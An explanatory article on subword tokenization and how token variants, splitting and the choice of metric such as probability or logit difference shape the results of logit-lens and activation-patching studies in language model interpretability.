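# Tokenization and the definition of prediction targets in language model interpretability

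## Tokens, next-token prediction and the tools that read it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text one token at a time. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark, a space or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into tokens before the model runs and converts the model's output tokens back into text afterwards. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network. They usually ask about words, names, numbers or answers, but the network's output covers only tokens. To measure "the prediction", they must therefore first choose a prediction target, which is the token, set of tokens or string whose score will represent the model's answer.

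### From words to pieces of words

*Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021) traces how the meaning of "token" shifted from something close to a space-separated word to a piece of a word. Under the older meaning, a model had one vocabulary entry per word, so it had no entry for words missing from its training text. The usual fix was a single placeholder for all unknown words, which is of little use when the model has to generate text.

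The words left out of a vocabulary are often ones people care about. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) looked at 100 rare words from German training text and found 56 compounds and 21 names. Splitting text into characters would cover every word, but it produces long sequences, which take more computation to process. Sennrich and colleagues instead adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm that Philip Gage published in 1994. BPE generally represents frequent words as one token and rare words as several. In *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations*, Tempus, Whittington and colleagues (2026) still describe BPE as the de facto standard, used in virtually all modern large language models.

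### Byte-pair encoding on a small corpus

BPE has a training procedure, which runs once and produces a vocabulary, and an encoding procedure, which applies that vocabulary to any text afterwards. Training goes like this:

1. Split every word of a corpus into characters. These characters are the starting vocabulary.
2. Count every pair of adjacent symbols, weighting each word by how often it occurs.
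3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, add that symbol to the vocabulary, and write the merge at the end of a list.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose.

Suppose a corpus contains "low" 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. (Sennrich and colleagues use the same four words in their published code, but with an end-of-word symbol that this example omits.) The pair e+s occurs 9 times, 6 in "newest" and 3 in "widest", and so does s+t. If ties are broken in reading order, e+s merges first.

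| Merge | Pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

Each merge changes the pair counts for the next round. At the start, w+e occurs 8 times, only slightly less often than the most frequent pairs. After the first merge it occurs 2 times, because the second "e" of "newest" is now part of "es".

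Ten letters and four merges make a vocabulary of 14 tokens. Three more merges (n+e, ne+w, new+est) would turn "newest" into a single token, while "lower", with its 2 occurrences, would still be low+e+r. BPE chooses merges only by frequency, so it produces both "est", which is an English suffix, and "lo", which means nothing. The token "lo" stays in the vocabulary even though every "lo" in the corpus is now part of "low". Tempus and colleagues count such intermediate tokens among the weaknesses of BPE.

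To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merge list from first to last. *AdaptBPE* (Liyanage and Yvon, 2026) describes this procedure formally. The word "lowest", which never occurs in the corpus, starts as l o w e s t, becomes l o w es t after the first merge, then l o w est, then lo w est, and ends as low+est. The capitalized "Low" stays in single letters because the list contains l+o but not L+o, and "o" and "w" merge only when "lo" already exists. The encodings of "low" and "Low" therefore share no tokens. Strictly speaking, the capital L is not in this vocabulary, and in the original scheme a character that never occurred in training stays unknown.

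The encoder returns one token sequence for each string, called the canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary usually allows others. Tempus and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary containing d, o, g, do and og, which allows "dog" to be split as do+g, d+og or d+o+g. Similarly, lo+w+est is a valid spelling of "lowest" that the toy tokenizer never produces.

### Bytes, word boundaries and spaces

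GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and many interpretability studies still use, solved the unknown-character problem by starting from bytes. Computers commonly store text in UTF-8, where an English letter takes one byte and most other characters take two to four. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) note in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a starting vocabulary of all Unicode characters would have over 130,000 entries before the first merge. There are only 256 possible bytes, and a tokenizer with all of them in its vocabulary can encode any string. At worst, "Low" becomes three byte tokens. GPT-2's finished vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Liyanage and Yvon give about 128,000 for Llama-3 and 250,880 for BLOOM, a multilingual model.

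Counting pairs over raw text can also fill the vocabulary with variants of one common word. Radford and colleagues found that BPE created separate vocabulary entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They prevented this by forbidding merges across character categories, so that letters never merge with punctuation. This is a form of pre-tokenization, which cuts text into chunks before BPE runs and allows merges only inside a chunk. According to Liyanage and Yvon, most implementations include such a step, which keeps tokens from spanning two words. Some newer tokenizers lift this restriction and allow tokens such as " of the". *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, part of Hugging Face's course, describes an earlier step called normalization, which rewrites equivalent characters in a standard form and in some tokenizers also lowercases the text.

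Radford and colleagues made an exception for the space, which may merge with the word that follows it. GPT-2's vocabulary therefore has separate entries for " the", with the space inside the token, and "the". Each entry has a number, but the numbers don't show how entries are related. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives 379 for " at" and 262 for " the". Digits are tokenized about as irregularly, and in the same guide's examples 127 is one token while 677 is two.

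A leading space is hard to see in print, so software shows it with a marker. GPT-2's tokenizer uses Ġ, so "hello world!" appears as the tokens hello, Ġworld and !. *Representation of Byte-Level Byte Pair Encoding Tokens* explains that the space is character 32 in Unicode and the tokenizer shifts it by 256 for display, which gives character 288, Ġ.

SentencePiece, a tokenizer library from Google, writes ▁ instead. It treats the space as an ordinary character (Kudo and Richardson, 2018), so "Hello world." might become Hello, ▁wor, ld and a full stop. Joining the tokens and turning each ▁ back into a space restores the text exactly. Sennrich's software does the opposite, marking breaks inside words with @@. Kudo and Richardson object that this loses runs of several spaces.

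The markers also differ at the start of a text. GPT-2's tokenizer adds no space before the first word, whereas the command-line example in Kudo and Richardson's paper has ▁ before the first word too. With some tokenizers, a word can therefore be one token at the start of a prompt and a different one in the middle of a sentence.

### Unigram and WordPiece

Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* lists two alternatives to BPE. The first, Unigram, has no merge list. It gives each piece in its vocabulary a probability and scores a segmentation by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022) describes how the tokenizer arranges all pieces that fit the text into a lattice of possible paths, then uses a Viterbi search to find the most probable one. Suppose "low" has probability 0.02, "est" 0.03, "lo" 0.01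 and "west" 0.02. For the word "lowest", low+est scores 0.0006 and lo+west scores 0.0002, so the tokenizer returns low+est. Unlike BPE, which adds pieces to its vocabulary during training, Unigram starts with a large set of candidate pieces and removes some.

WordPiece, which Google used for BERT, builds its vocabulary by merging, but it favours pairs whose parts seldom occur apart. A pair's score is usually described as its count divided by the product of its parts' counts. In the toy corpus, "i" and "d" occur only side by side, in "widest", so i+d scores 3/(3 × 3), or 0.33, while e+s scores 9/(17 × 9), or 0.06. To encode a word, WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning, then does the same with what remains, and puts ## in front of every piece after the first. SentencePiece, often listed as a tokenization algorithm, is a library that implements both BPE and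 Unigram.

Whichever algorithm produced the vocabulary, the model ends up with a fixed list of tokens and one output for each.

### How a model arrives at a prediction

A language model might continue the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with " Paris". To do so, it looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, or activation. The sequence of hidden states at one position, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the model can combine the whole prompt only at the last position, " in". It predicts the next token from there.

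In the largest version of GPT-2 the final hidden state has 1,600 numbers, while the vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The unembedding matrix gets from one to the other. It has one row of 1,600 numbers for each token, and after a step that rescales the hidden state h, the row wᵢ for token i gives that token's logit, an unnormalized score:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

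pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Imagine a vocabulary of only four tokens, with logits of 5 for " Paris", 4 for " the", 2 for "Paris" without a space and 1 for " Rome". The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 213.1, and the probabilities come to 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. Only the gaps between logits matter. Adding 10 to all four would leave every probability as it was, and a gap of 1 always makes one token e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the other. (Whether to measure logits, gaps between logits or probabilities is a choice with consequences of its own.)

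The four probabilities must add up to 1, so if the logit of "Paris" rose and the other three stayed the same, the probability of " Paris" would fall, just as the probability of " Rome" would. The formula does not account for the fact that "Paris" and " Paris" name the same city.

A model computes a distribution of this kind at every position, but each distribution covers only the next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that getting a second token requires appending the first to the input and running the model again. An answer that takes several tokens therefore has no entry in any single distribution. Its probability has to be calculated by multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on.

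### The logit lens and activation patching

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the unembedding matrix can also be applied to those from earlier layers. The logit lens does this to show which tokens an intermediate state favours. The forum post that named the method, *interpreting GPT*, tried it on GPT-2 with text from a research abstract. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token at some intermediate layers was "oreceptor", and later layers converged on "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". The author cautioned that the lens shows only some of the information in a hidden state. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in a middle layer, so a reading from that layer is weak evidence about what the model will output or what it relies on.

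Activation patching tests which activations a model relies on by replacing them. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts and three runs. A source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris", and a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". In the third run, the researcher uses the target prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the source run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to cause the change in this context. If the output stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else. In practice, researchers repeat this across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, and plot how far the output moves each time.

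Both methods give their results in tokens, which are easiest to read when the answer is a single token. Some words take several, such as "Colosseum", which takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop on the logit lens with thirteen philosophy graduate students. One student gave the model a series of pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) that ended with "pilot" and a blank. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first. Lincroft and colleagues presume that this was the start of "copilot". It probably was, but many English words begin with "co", and the distribution at that position is not enough to tell which one this was.

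Even a seemingly easy answer like Paris can be written with different tokens. The imaginary model above gives 0.70 to " Paris" and 0.03 to the same name without a space, and some of the 0.26 on " the" may belong to continuations such as " the French capital". A full vocabulary would add the name in capitals and every sequence of smaller pieces that spells it. Because the model gives probabilities to tokens, measuring the probability of the answer Paris requires deciding which of these forms to count.

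## Why one word has several tokens

The forms that might count as "Paris" arise in four ways, and each causes a different measurement problem. All four occur with the word "signature" in the tokenizer of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) lists about thirty spellings of the word with their tokens, and these examples come from that list.

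| Relation | Meaning | Example in GPT-J's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | Whole tokens differ only in a leading space or in capitals | " signature" and " Signature" are one token each |
| Splitting | A spelling of the word needs several tokens | "signature" without a space is sign+ature |
| Partial tokens | The vocabulary also holds a beginning of the word | " sign" is a token |
| Alternative segmentations | Other token sequences spell the same string | " sign" followed by "ature" also spells " signature" |

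### Variants and splitting

Common words usually have several forms in a tokenizer's vocabulary. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, examined cl100k, the tokenizer of GPT-4. A word can have six forms in cl100k, because it can be capitalized in three ways (the, The, THE), each with or without a preceding space. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 as single tokens. These words have an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 of them have all six.

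Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, report that "apple" occurs even more often, 11 times in GPT-4's vocabulary. Punctuation is probably part of the reason. Unlike GPT-2's tokenizer, GPT-4's (cl100k) can merge a punctuation mark with the letters after it, so "(strawberry" starts with the token "(str".

A researcher can read the probabilities of all the variants at one position, because they are entries in the same next-token distribution, and add them if that makes sense for the prompt. Variants also cause problems for search engines that match queries to documents by token. *SPARSEUP* (2026) gives the example of Paris, which has four entries, with and without a space and a capital. A query containing one form misses a document that contains only another. *SPARSEUP* groups the variants and keeps the largest weight in each group.

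Splitting is harder to deal with, since no single logit stands for the whole word. A leading space can also determine whether a word splits. According to Land and Meister, 5,178 words in cl100k are one token with the space and several without it, or the reverse. In GPT-J's tokenizer, " dictionary" is one token but "dictionary" is d+ictionary. A researcher could check that " dictionary" is a single token, then use the word in a prompt where no space precedes it, and end up with "d" as the first token of the answer.

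Small changes to a word can replace most of its tokens. The word "dictionaries" is split into "d"+"iction"+"aries" without a leading space and " diction"+"aries" with one. The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d"+"icion"+"ary". These three strings and the two forms of "dictionary" use eight different tokens in total.

### Partial tokens and alternative segmentations

GPT-J's tokenizer splits "schematics" into sche+mat+ics, although its vocabulary also contains "schema" and "schematic". A model that is about to write "schematics" can assign probability to all three beginnings, but only "sche" starts the word's canonical tokenization. A study that uses only "sche" as its target therefore misses any probability assigned to the other two. Counting those two as well can mislead, because both are also complete words, and a high score for either may have nothing to do with "schematics".

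The longer beginnings also allow other segmentations, here schema+tics and schematic+s. The encoder never returns these for "schematics", and a model normally trains only on what the encoder returns. The model can still generate such sequences, as Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) found in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. They ran each prompt 100 times with different random seeds and looked for outputs with identical text but different numbers of tokens. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into the same German text with 26 tokens in one run and 28 in another, splitting "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently.

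Chatzi and colleagues observed this in GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen models, but not in the Gemini model they tested. It was more common outside English, and it mattered to them because customers pay per token. For interpretability, it means that the canonical sequence can have a lower probability than the string, by an amount that depends on the model and the text.

### Numbers and characters written as bytes

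Numbers split as well. Some tokenizers avoid the irregular splits of GPT-2's vocabulary by cutting every run of digits into groups of three or into single digits. With groups of three counted from the left, 1234567 becomes 123+456+7, and the token 123 can be a complete answer or the beginning of 1234. With single digits, 1, 15 and 1900 all begin with the token 1.

A single character can also take several tokens. *I blame the tokenizer*, a blog post about interpretability work on Llama-2, gives two emoji as examples. The globe 🌍 has its own token, but the laughing face 😂 does not, so the tokenizer uses one token for each of its four UTF-8 bytes: 240, 159, 152 and 130. The token numbers are three higher than the byte values (243, 162, 155 and 133) because the vocabulary starts with three special tokens. None of these tokens has a meaning of its own. Byte 240 also begins most other emoji, so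 a high probability for it shows little more than that an emoji is likely.

Ordinary writing in other scripts has a milder form of this problem. Most Arabic letters take two bytes, and a tokenizer trained on little Arabic has few merges for them. In the *LLM literacy series*, an example Arabic sentence of 43 characters takes 34 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and 19 with GPT-5's. Languages with many inflections also need more tokens, even in the Latin alphabet. Rabe and colleagues list forms of the German adjective "hoch" (high), such as "hohen", "höher" and "höchsten", which use 19 different tokens before counting changes in capitalization or spacing.

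### How the surrounding text selects the form

The token for "red" in "a red car" is " red", which includes the preceding space, but directly after an opening quotation mark it is "red". The word is normally capitalised at the start of a sentence, so the token is " Red" after an earlier sentence and "Red" at the beginning of a text. A model that has learned these patterns will favour the variant that fits the end of the prompt, even if the researcher had a different one in mind.

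*I blame the tokenizer* designs its prompts around the fact that Llama-2 usually encodes words with a leading space. The prompts list French words with their German translations, all in quotation marks, and end with an opening quotation mark where the translation of "livre" (book) should follow. Normally this would call for "Buch" without a space. The paper puts a space before the word inside the quotation marks in every example, so that the pattern leads to " Buch" instead.

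Llama-2's tokenizer inserts a space before the isolated string "hello" and returns the single token ▁hello, number 22172. Other tokenizers, including Llama-3's, do not add this space. The same code for looking up the token number of "hello" therefore returns the spaced variant for Llama-2 and the unspaced one for GPT-2. Either can be the wrong target. After "She said", the GPT-2 lookup gives a token that would produce "saidhello", while after an opening quotation mark, the Llama-2 lookup gives a token with an unwanted space. Neither lookup produces an error message, so researchers can see the mistake only if they convert the number back into a token and look for the space marker.

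The added space also breaks prompts assembled from parts. All the translation prompts began with the same text, so the author wanted to process that text once, store the results, and run only the different endings. But tokenizing each ending separately added an extra space at its start. Deleting the first token did not always work, because the space was sometimes its own token and sometimes part of the first word. The author eventually put 🌍 in front of every ending before tokenizing it. No token in Llama-2's vocabulary combines this emoji with anything else, so the first two tokens were always ▁ and 🌍, and the author could delete them.

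### How many tokenizations long words have in practice

Kaushal and Mahowald counted how often such differences occur in the Pile, a large text collection GPT-J was trained on. They searched one sixth of it for 466 frequent English words, nearly all of at least eight letters. They ignored capitalization and accepted strings one edit away from the word (one letter added, removed or changed) to catch misspellings. They discarded matches inside longer words and matches at least as close to a different dictionary word, so that "projection" would not count as a misspelling of "protection".

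On average, a word had about 213 tokenizations. Capitalization alone accounted for about six. Adding forms with a preceding space raised the number to about 18 in the paper's results table, although its text gives about 13. The rest probably came from misspellings and spelling variants. For instance, the misspelling "signnature" becomes sign+nature, whose second token is a different English word.

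The figure of 213 counts distinct tokenizations, so a typing error that occurs once in 250 gigabytes of text adds as much to it as the standard spelling. The figure is also higher for more frequent words, rising from about 82 in the least frequent group to about 336 in the most frequent. So it does not show how much probability a model will put on unusual forms. For a typical prompt with correct spelling, the few forms that differ in capitals and spacing matter far more than the other 200 or so.

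The variety may help models learn that different tokens spell related strings. Kaushal and Mahowald trained small classifiers to detect whether a token contains a given letter from its embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. With GPT-J's embeddings the classifiers scored 93.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with 48.4 with random vectors. A model that has learned spelling can connect " signature" with sign+ature without memorizing the pair. To test whether varied tokenization helps models learn spelling, they trained simple word vectors on text with some words split at random. The score rose from 63.2 to 66.0 when each word had a 5% chance of a random split and fell to 62.3 at 50%. This supports the idea, but the effect is small, and the test did not involve training a transformer like GPT-J.

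### Whether models treat variants as equivalent

If a model treated "now" and "Now" as the same word, choosing between them as a target would hardly matter. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, studied how far models generalize across such pairs. They call two tokens near duplicates if they differ only in whitespace, capitals or a plural ending, and measure how much a vocabulary shrinks when all near duplicates merge:

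near-duplicate rate = 1 − (entries after merging) / (entries before merging)

A vocabulary of "now", "Now", " now", " Now" and " cat" would shrink from five entries to two, a rate of 60%.

| Vocabulary | Entries | Near-duplicate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 65,000 | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100,000 | 43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 37% |
| Llama 1 and 2 | 32,000 | 35% |

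These rates include plurals, which most researchers would not count as variants of one answer. The plural rule is also crude, since it drops a final "s" from any token of at least four characters. For GPT-4's vocabulary, merging tokens that differ only in spacing gives 19%, and merging those that differ only in capitalization gives 24%.

To measure how duplicate tokens affect a model's predictions, Schäfer and colleagues first created duplicates with identical meanings. They took a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens, made a second copy of each, and replaced every token in the training text with one of its two copies at random. They then trained a small GPT-2-style model on 1.2 billion tokens of books. For evaluation, they added the probabilities of both copies so that the model was not penalized for failing to guess which one had been chosen. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions;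 a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original vocabulary, all data | 21.9 |
| Original vocabulary, 85% of the data | 22.6 |
| Duplicated vocabulary, all data | 22.7 |
| Original vocabulary, 50% of the data | 25.3 |

Each copy occurred only half as often as the original token, but the duplicated model performed about as well as a model trained on 85% of the data without duplication. If it had learned nothing about one copy from the other, its result should have been close to that of training on half the data. The duplicated model needed roughly 17% more data to catch up, and a model about three times as large showed the same loss of data efficiency.

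After training, the embeddings of the two copies had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Copies of frequent tokens were more alike than copies of rare ones, and the model predicted rare tokens worst. When Schäfer and colleagues trained the model further on language tasks using only one copy of each token, it did equally well on inputs made of the other copies. So the model used most of what the copies had in common, though it still had to learn from data that they were the same.

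Merging natural near duplicates made the model worse, whereas it should have helped slightly if the duplicates were equivalent too. Perplexity rose from 21.80 to 22.14 when Schäfer and colleagues merged tokens that differ in spacing, and from 21.50 to 21.87 when they merged tokens that differ in capitalization. They compare the damage to losing 5–10% of the training data. The average cosine similarity of natural pairs was only about 0.4. Adding an input signal that marked which tokens a merge had changed removed most of the damage, but merging still brought no gain.

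One word probably has several tokens because spaces and capitals carry information. Schäfer and colleagues inspected 100 pairs of tokens that differ only in a leading space and judged 53 to have very similar meanings, such as " held" and the "held" in "long-held". About half of the rest clearly differed, like the word " he" and the "he" in "breathe", and the others were too short to judge. Distinguishing the variants is therefore useful to a model, even when a researcher would accept either as the same answer. A measurement on one variant can't be assumed to hold for the others, and whether an unspaced token represents the same word depends on the text before it.

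These models had about 100 million parameters and were trained on English, with some checks at three times that size. Much larger models may generalize better. Merging can also help if it keeps the information about spaces and capitals. Land and Meister replaced the leading space with markers at word boundaries, so "together" has the same form after a space and after a quotation mark, and the original text can still be recovered. In models of 298 million parameters, each of several versions of this scheme predicted English and Russian text better than the usual convention, by up to about 1% in English, but Korean did not improve. Schäfer and colleagues merged only existing tokens, but Land and Meister also unified words that had been one token in one form and several in the other, which may explain part of the gain. They could not separate the benefit of removing duplicates from that of marking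 word boundaries.

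## What is measured at the target token

After choosing a target token, such as " Paris" with its leading space, a researcher has to turn the model's output into a number. The usual measures are all computed from the same logits, but one can show an effect from an intervention when another shows none, and a change of spelling affects them differently.

### Six measures of one prediction

The imaginary model from earlier gave logits of 5 to " Paris", 4 to " the", 2 to "Paris" and 1 to " Rome". To have both spellings of both cities, we now add the token "Rome", without a space, with a logit of −2. Its probability is only 0.0006, so the other probabilities stay the same to two decimals. In the table, r is the correct token and r′ is a wrong token that the researcher picks for comparison, here " Rome".

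| Measure | Definition | Value for " Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | zᵣ | 5 |
| Probability | pᵣ = exp(zᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | 0.70 |
| Log probability | log pᵣ (natural logarithm) | −0.36 |
| Logit difference | zᵣ − zᵣ′ | 4 |
| Rank | Place of r when all tokens are sorted by logit | 1 |
| KL divergence | Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) | No target needed |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token has rank 1. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares two whole distributions, for example p from the normal run and q from a run with an intervention. It is 0 if they are identical and grows as they become more different, whichever tokens' probabilities differ.

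The logit difference has a useful property that follows from the softmax formula. Taking the logarithm of a probability gives

log pᵣ = zᵣ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another:

log pᵣ − log pᵣ′ = zᵣ − zᵣ′

A logit difference is therefore also a difference in log probability, and the logits of other tokens do not affect it. In the example, " Paris" is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable as " Rome". If the logit of " the" rose from 4 to 8, perhaps because "the French capital" had become a likely continuation, the probability of " Paris" would drop from 0.70 to 0.05, but the logit difference would still be 4.

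### When only the spelling changes

The three columns of changes show different interventions on this model. The first swaps the logits of " Paris" and "Paris" and changes nothing else. The second swaps the logits of the spellings with and without a leading space for both Paris and Rome, as might happen if the model came to expect a word directly after an opening quotation mark. The third changes the model's answer by swapping the logits of Paris and Rome in both spellings.

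| Measure | Before | Only Paris loses its space | Both cities lose their space | Answer changes to Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of " Paris" | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of " Paris" | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Log probability of " Paris" | −0.36 | −3.36 | −3.36 | −4.36 |
| Rank of " Paris" | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Logit difference, " Paris" − " Rome" | 4 | 1 | 4 | −4 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 1.98 | 2.02 | 2.87 |
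| Probability of " Paris" plus "Paris" | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

A researcher who looked only at the probability of " Paris" would conclude in all three cases that the intervention had destroyed the model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is. The logit, log probability and rank would lead to nearly the same conclusion. KL divergence is also large in all three cases, correctly reflecting the change in output, but it does not show that two of the changes concern spelling.

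The logit difference stays at 4 when both cities lose their space, because the intervention lowers " Paris" and " Rome" equally, but it falls to 1 when only Paris loses its space. The logit difference is therefore unaffected by a change of spelling only if that change affects the right and wrong answers equally. The two tokens being compared also have to match in form, either both with a space or both without. Comparing " Paris" with "Rome" would give a difference of 7 that drops to 1 when the spaces disappear, even though the model still prefers Paris as strongly as before.

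Only the last row separates the spelling changes from the change of answer in every case. Adding up variants has its own complications, but even a rank-based measure can allow for some of the variants. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) counts the top token as correct if it differs from the first token of the answer only in spaces or capitals, on the grounds that strict matching would penalize correct answers. Under this rule, neither spelling change would affect accuracy. The paper also accepts a top token of at least two characters that is a prefix of the expected token. This is more lenient, since "Par" would count as correct for "Paris" even if the model was about to write "Parma".

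### Locating a fact in GPT-2 XL

Differences between measures also arise when spelling plays no part. The standard early comparison is by Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They examined a hypothesis of Meng and colleagues from the year before, that GPT-style models recall a fact mainly while processing the last token of its subject, in the MLP layers around the early middle of the network. (An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, whereas attention moves information between positions.)

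Their dataset has 145 pairs of prompts of equal length with different answers. One pair asks which cities the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are in, with " Paris" and " Kyoto" as targets. The main text reports 49.0% as GPT-2 XL's average accuracy on these prompts, while the appendix reports it as the average probability of the correct token, which is a different measure. The average logit difference was 6.85, so the model clearly favoured the right answer over the paired wrong one.

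Zhang and Nanda used activation patching to copy activations from the run on a clean prompt into the run on a corrupted one. They corrupted the subject in two ways. Token replacement exchanges it for the subject of the paired prompt, and Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at each token position in turn, and measured the effect of each patch in two ways:

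probability effect = P(r) in the patched run − P(r) in the corrupted run

logit-difference effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the other prompt's answer. The second formula gives 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result completely.

To compare positions, they summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided this by the effects at the middle subject tokens. A ratio of 1 means the two contribute equally. The division cancels the units, so a ratio of effects measured in probability can be compared with one measured in logit difference.

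| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token accounts for 81% of the combined effect if the measure is probability, but only 55% if it is logit difference. With noise, the figures are 64% and 44%, so which position matters more depends on the measure. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency when they patched a different number of layers at once and when they used GPT-J.

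The shape of the softmax function is probably much of the reason. In the five-token model, take the original logits as the clean run and the ones that favour Rome as the corrupted run. A patch that moves every logit halfway back gives " Paris" and " Rome" 3 each. It restores 50% of the logit difference, but the probability of " Paris" rises only from 0.01 to 0.21, which is 29% of the way. A complete patch is therefore 3.5 times as effective as a halfway patch when measured by probability, but only twice as effective when measured by logit difference. Measuring by probability makes positions with strong effects stand out more and moderate effects look smaller.

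### Components that lower the right answer

Measuring probability can also miss a component completely. Zhang and Nanda show this with indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Wang and colleagues had earlier identified the attention heads (the units that copy information from one position to another) involved in producing the answer "Mary". Two of these heads make the correct name less likely.

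Changing the second "John" in the prompt to "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". On these corrupted prompts, the model still gives "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. Restoring the original output of a head that suppresses "Mary" can therefore lower this average by at most 0.03, because a probability can't go below zero. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average over all heads, so a negative effect had to reach −0.027. One of the two suppressing heads reached only −0.022 and went undetected. When they used logit difference, which has no lower bound, they detected both heads.

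Replacing all the names with random ones reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, while logit difference still detected both. With Gaussian noise, the starting probability was 0.13, which was high enough for either measure to detect both heads.

Dividing by a small probability can exaggerate a patch's effect. Stolfo and colleagues studied arithmetic using a measure that includes the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. If a patch raises this probability from 0.001 to 0.05, the relative change is 49, even though the correct answer is still unlikely. This measure produced extremely sharp peaks in GPT-J, which Zhang and Nanda attributed to such small denominators.

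They recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. The models they tested are old and have at most 6 billion parameters, so the exact ratios may not hold for other models. But the floor at zero and the exponential curve are properties of the softmax function, so they apply to models of any size.

### Choosing a measure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also prefer logit difference, mainly because each component of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are, apart from a rescaling step, a linear function of the sum. A head can therefore easily add 1 to a logit difference, but it can't easily add 20 percentage points to a probability, since that change depends on what the other components have already contributed. For example, raising a logit by 2 takes a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.7%,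 or from 30% to 76%.

They illustrate this with a patching experiment in GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference corresponds to a jump in probability. Soon afterwards, both probability and log probability level off because the correct token is already the top prediction, even though its logit can keep growing. The rank changes abruptly around layer 15, where the correct token passes the last few tokens ranked above it, and is insensitive to the rest of the curve. A component that contributes a lot without moving the correct token past another token does not change the rank.

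Logit difference also removes effects that the researcher does not want to study. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model answer "Mary", but does not help it choose between "Mary" and "John". Subtracting the "John" logit from the "Mary" logit cancels this head's contribution. The logit or probability of "Mary" alone would include it.

Logit difference can rise even when a patch does not restore the behaviour. In the corrupted run, the wrong answer has a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely breaks the model will lower the wrong answer's logit and appear to help. Suppose the clean logit difference is 4, the corrupted one is −4, and a patch makes all logits equal. The logit difference becomes 0, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour, even though the probability of " Paris" in GPT-2 would be only 1 in 50,257, the same as every other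 token. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two answers separately to catch this.

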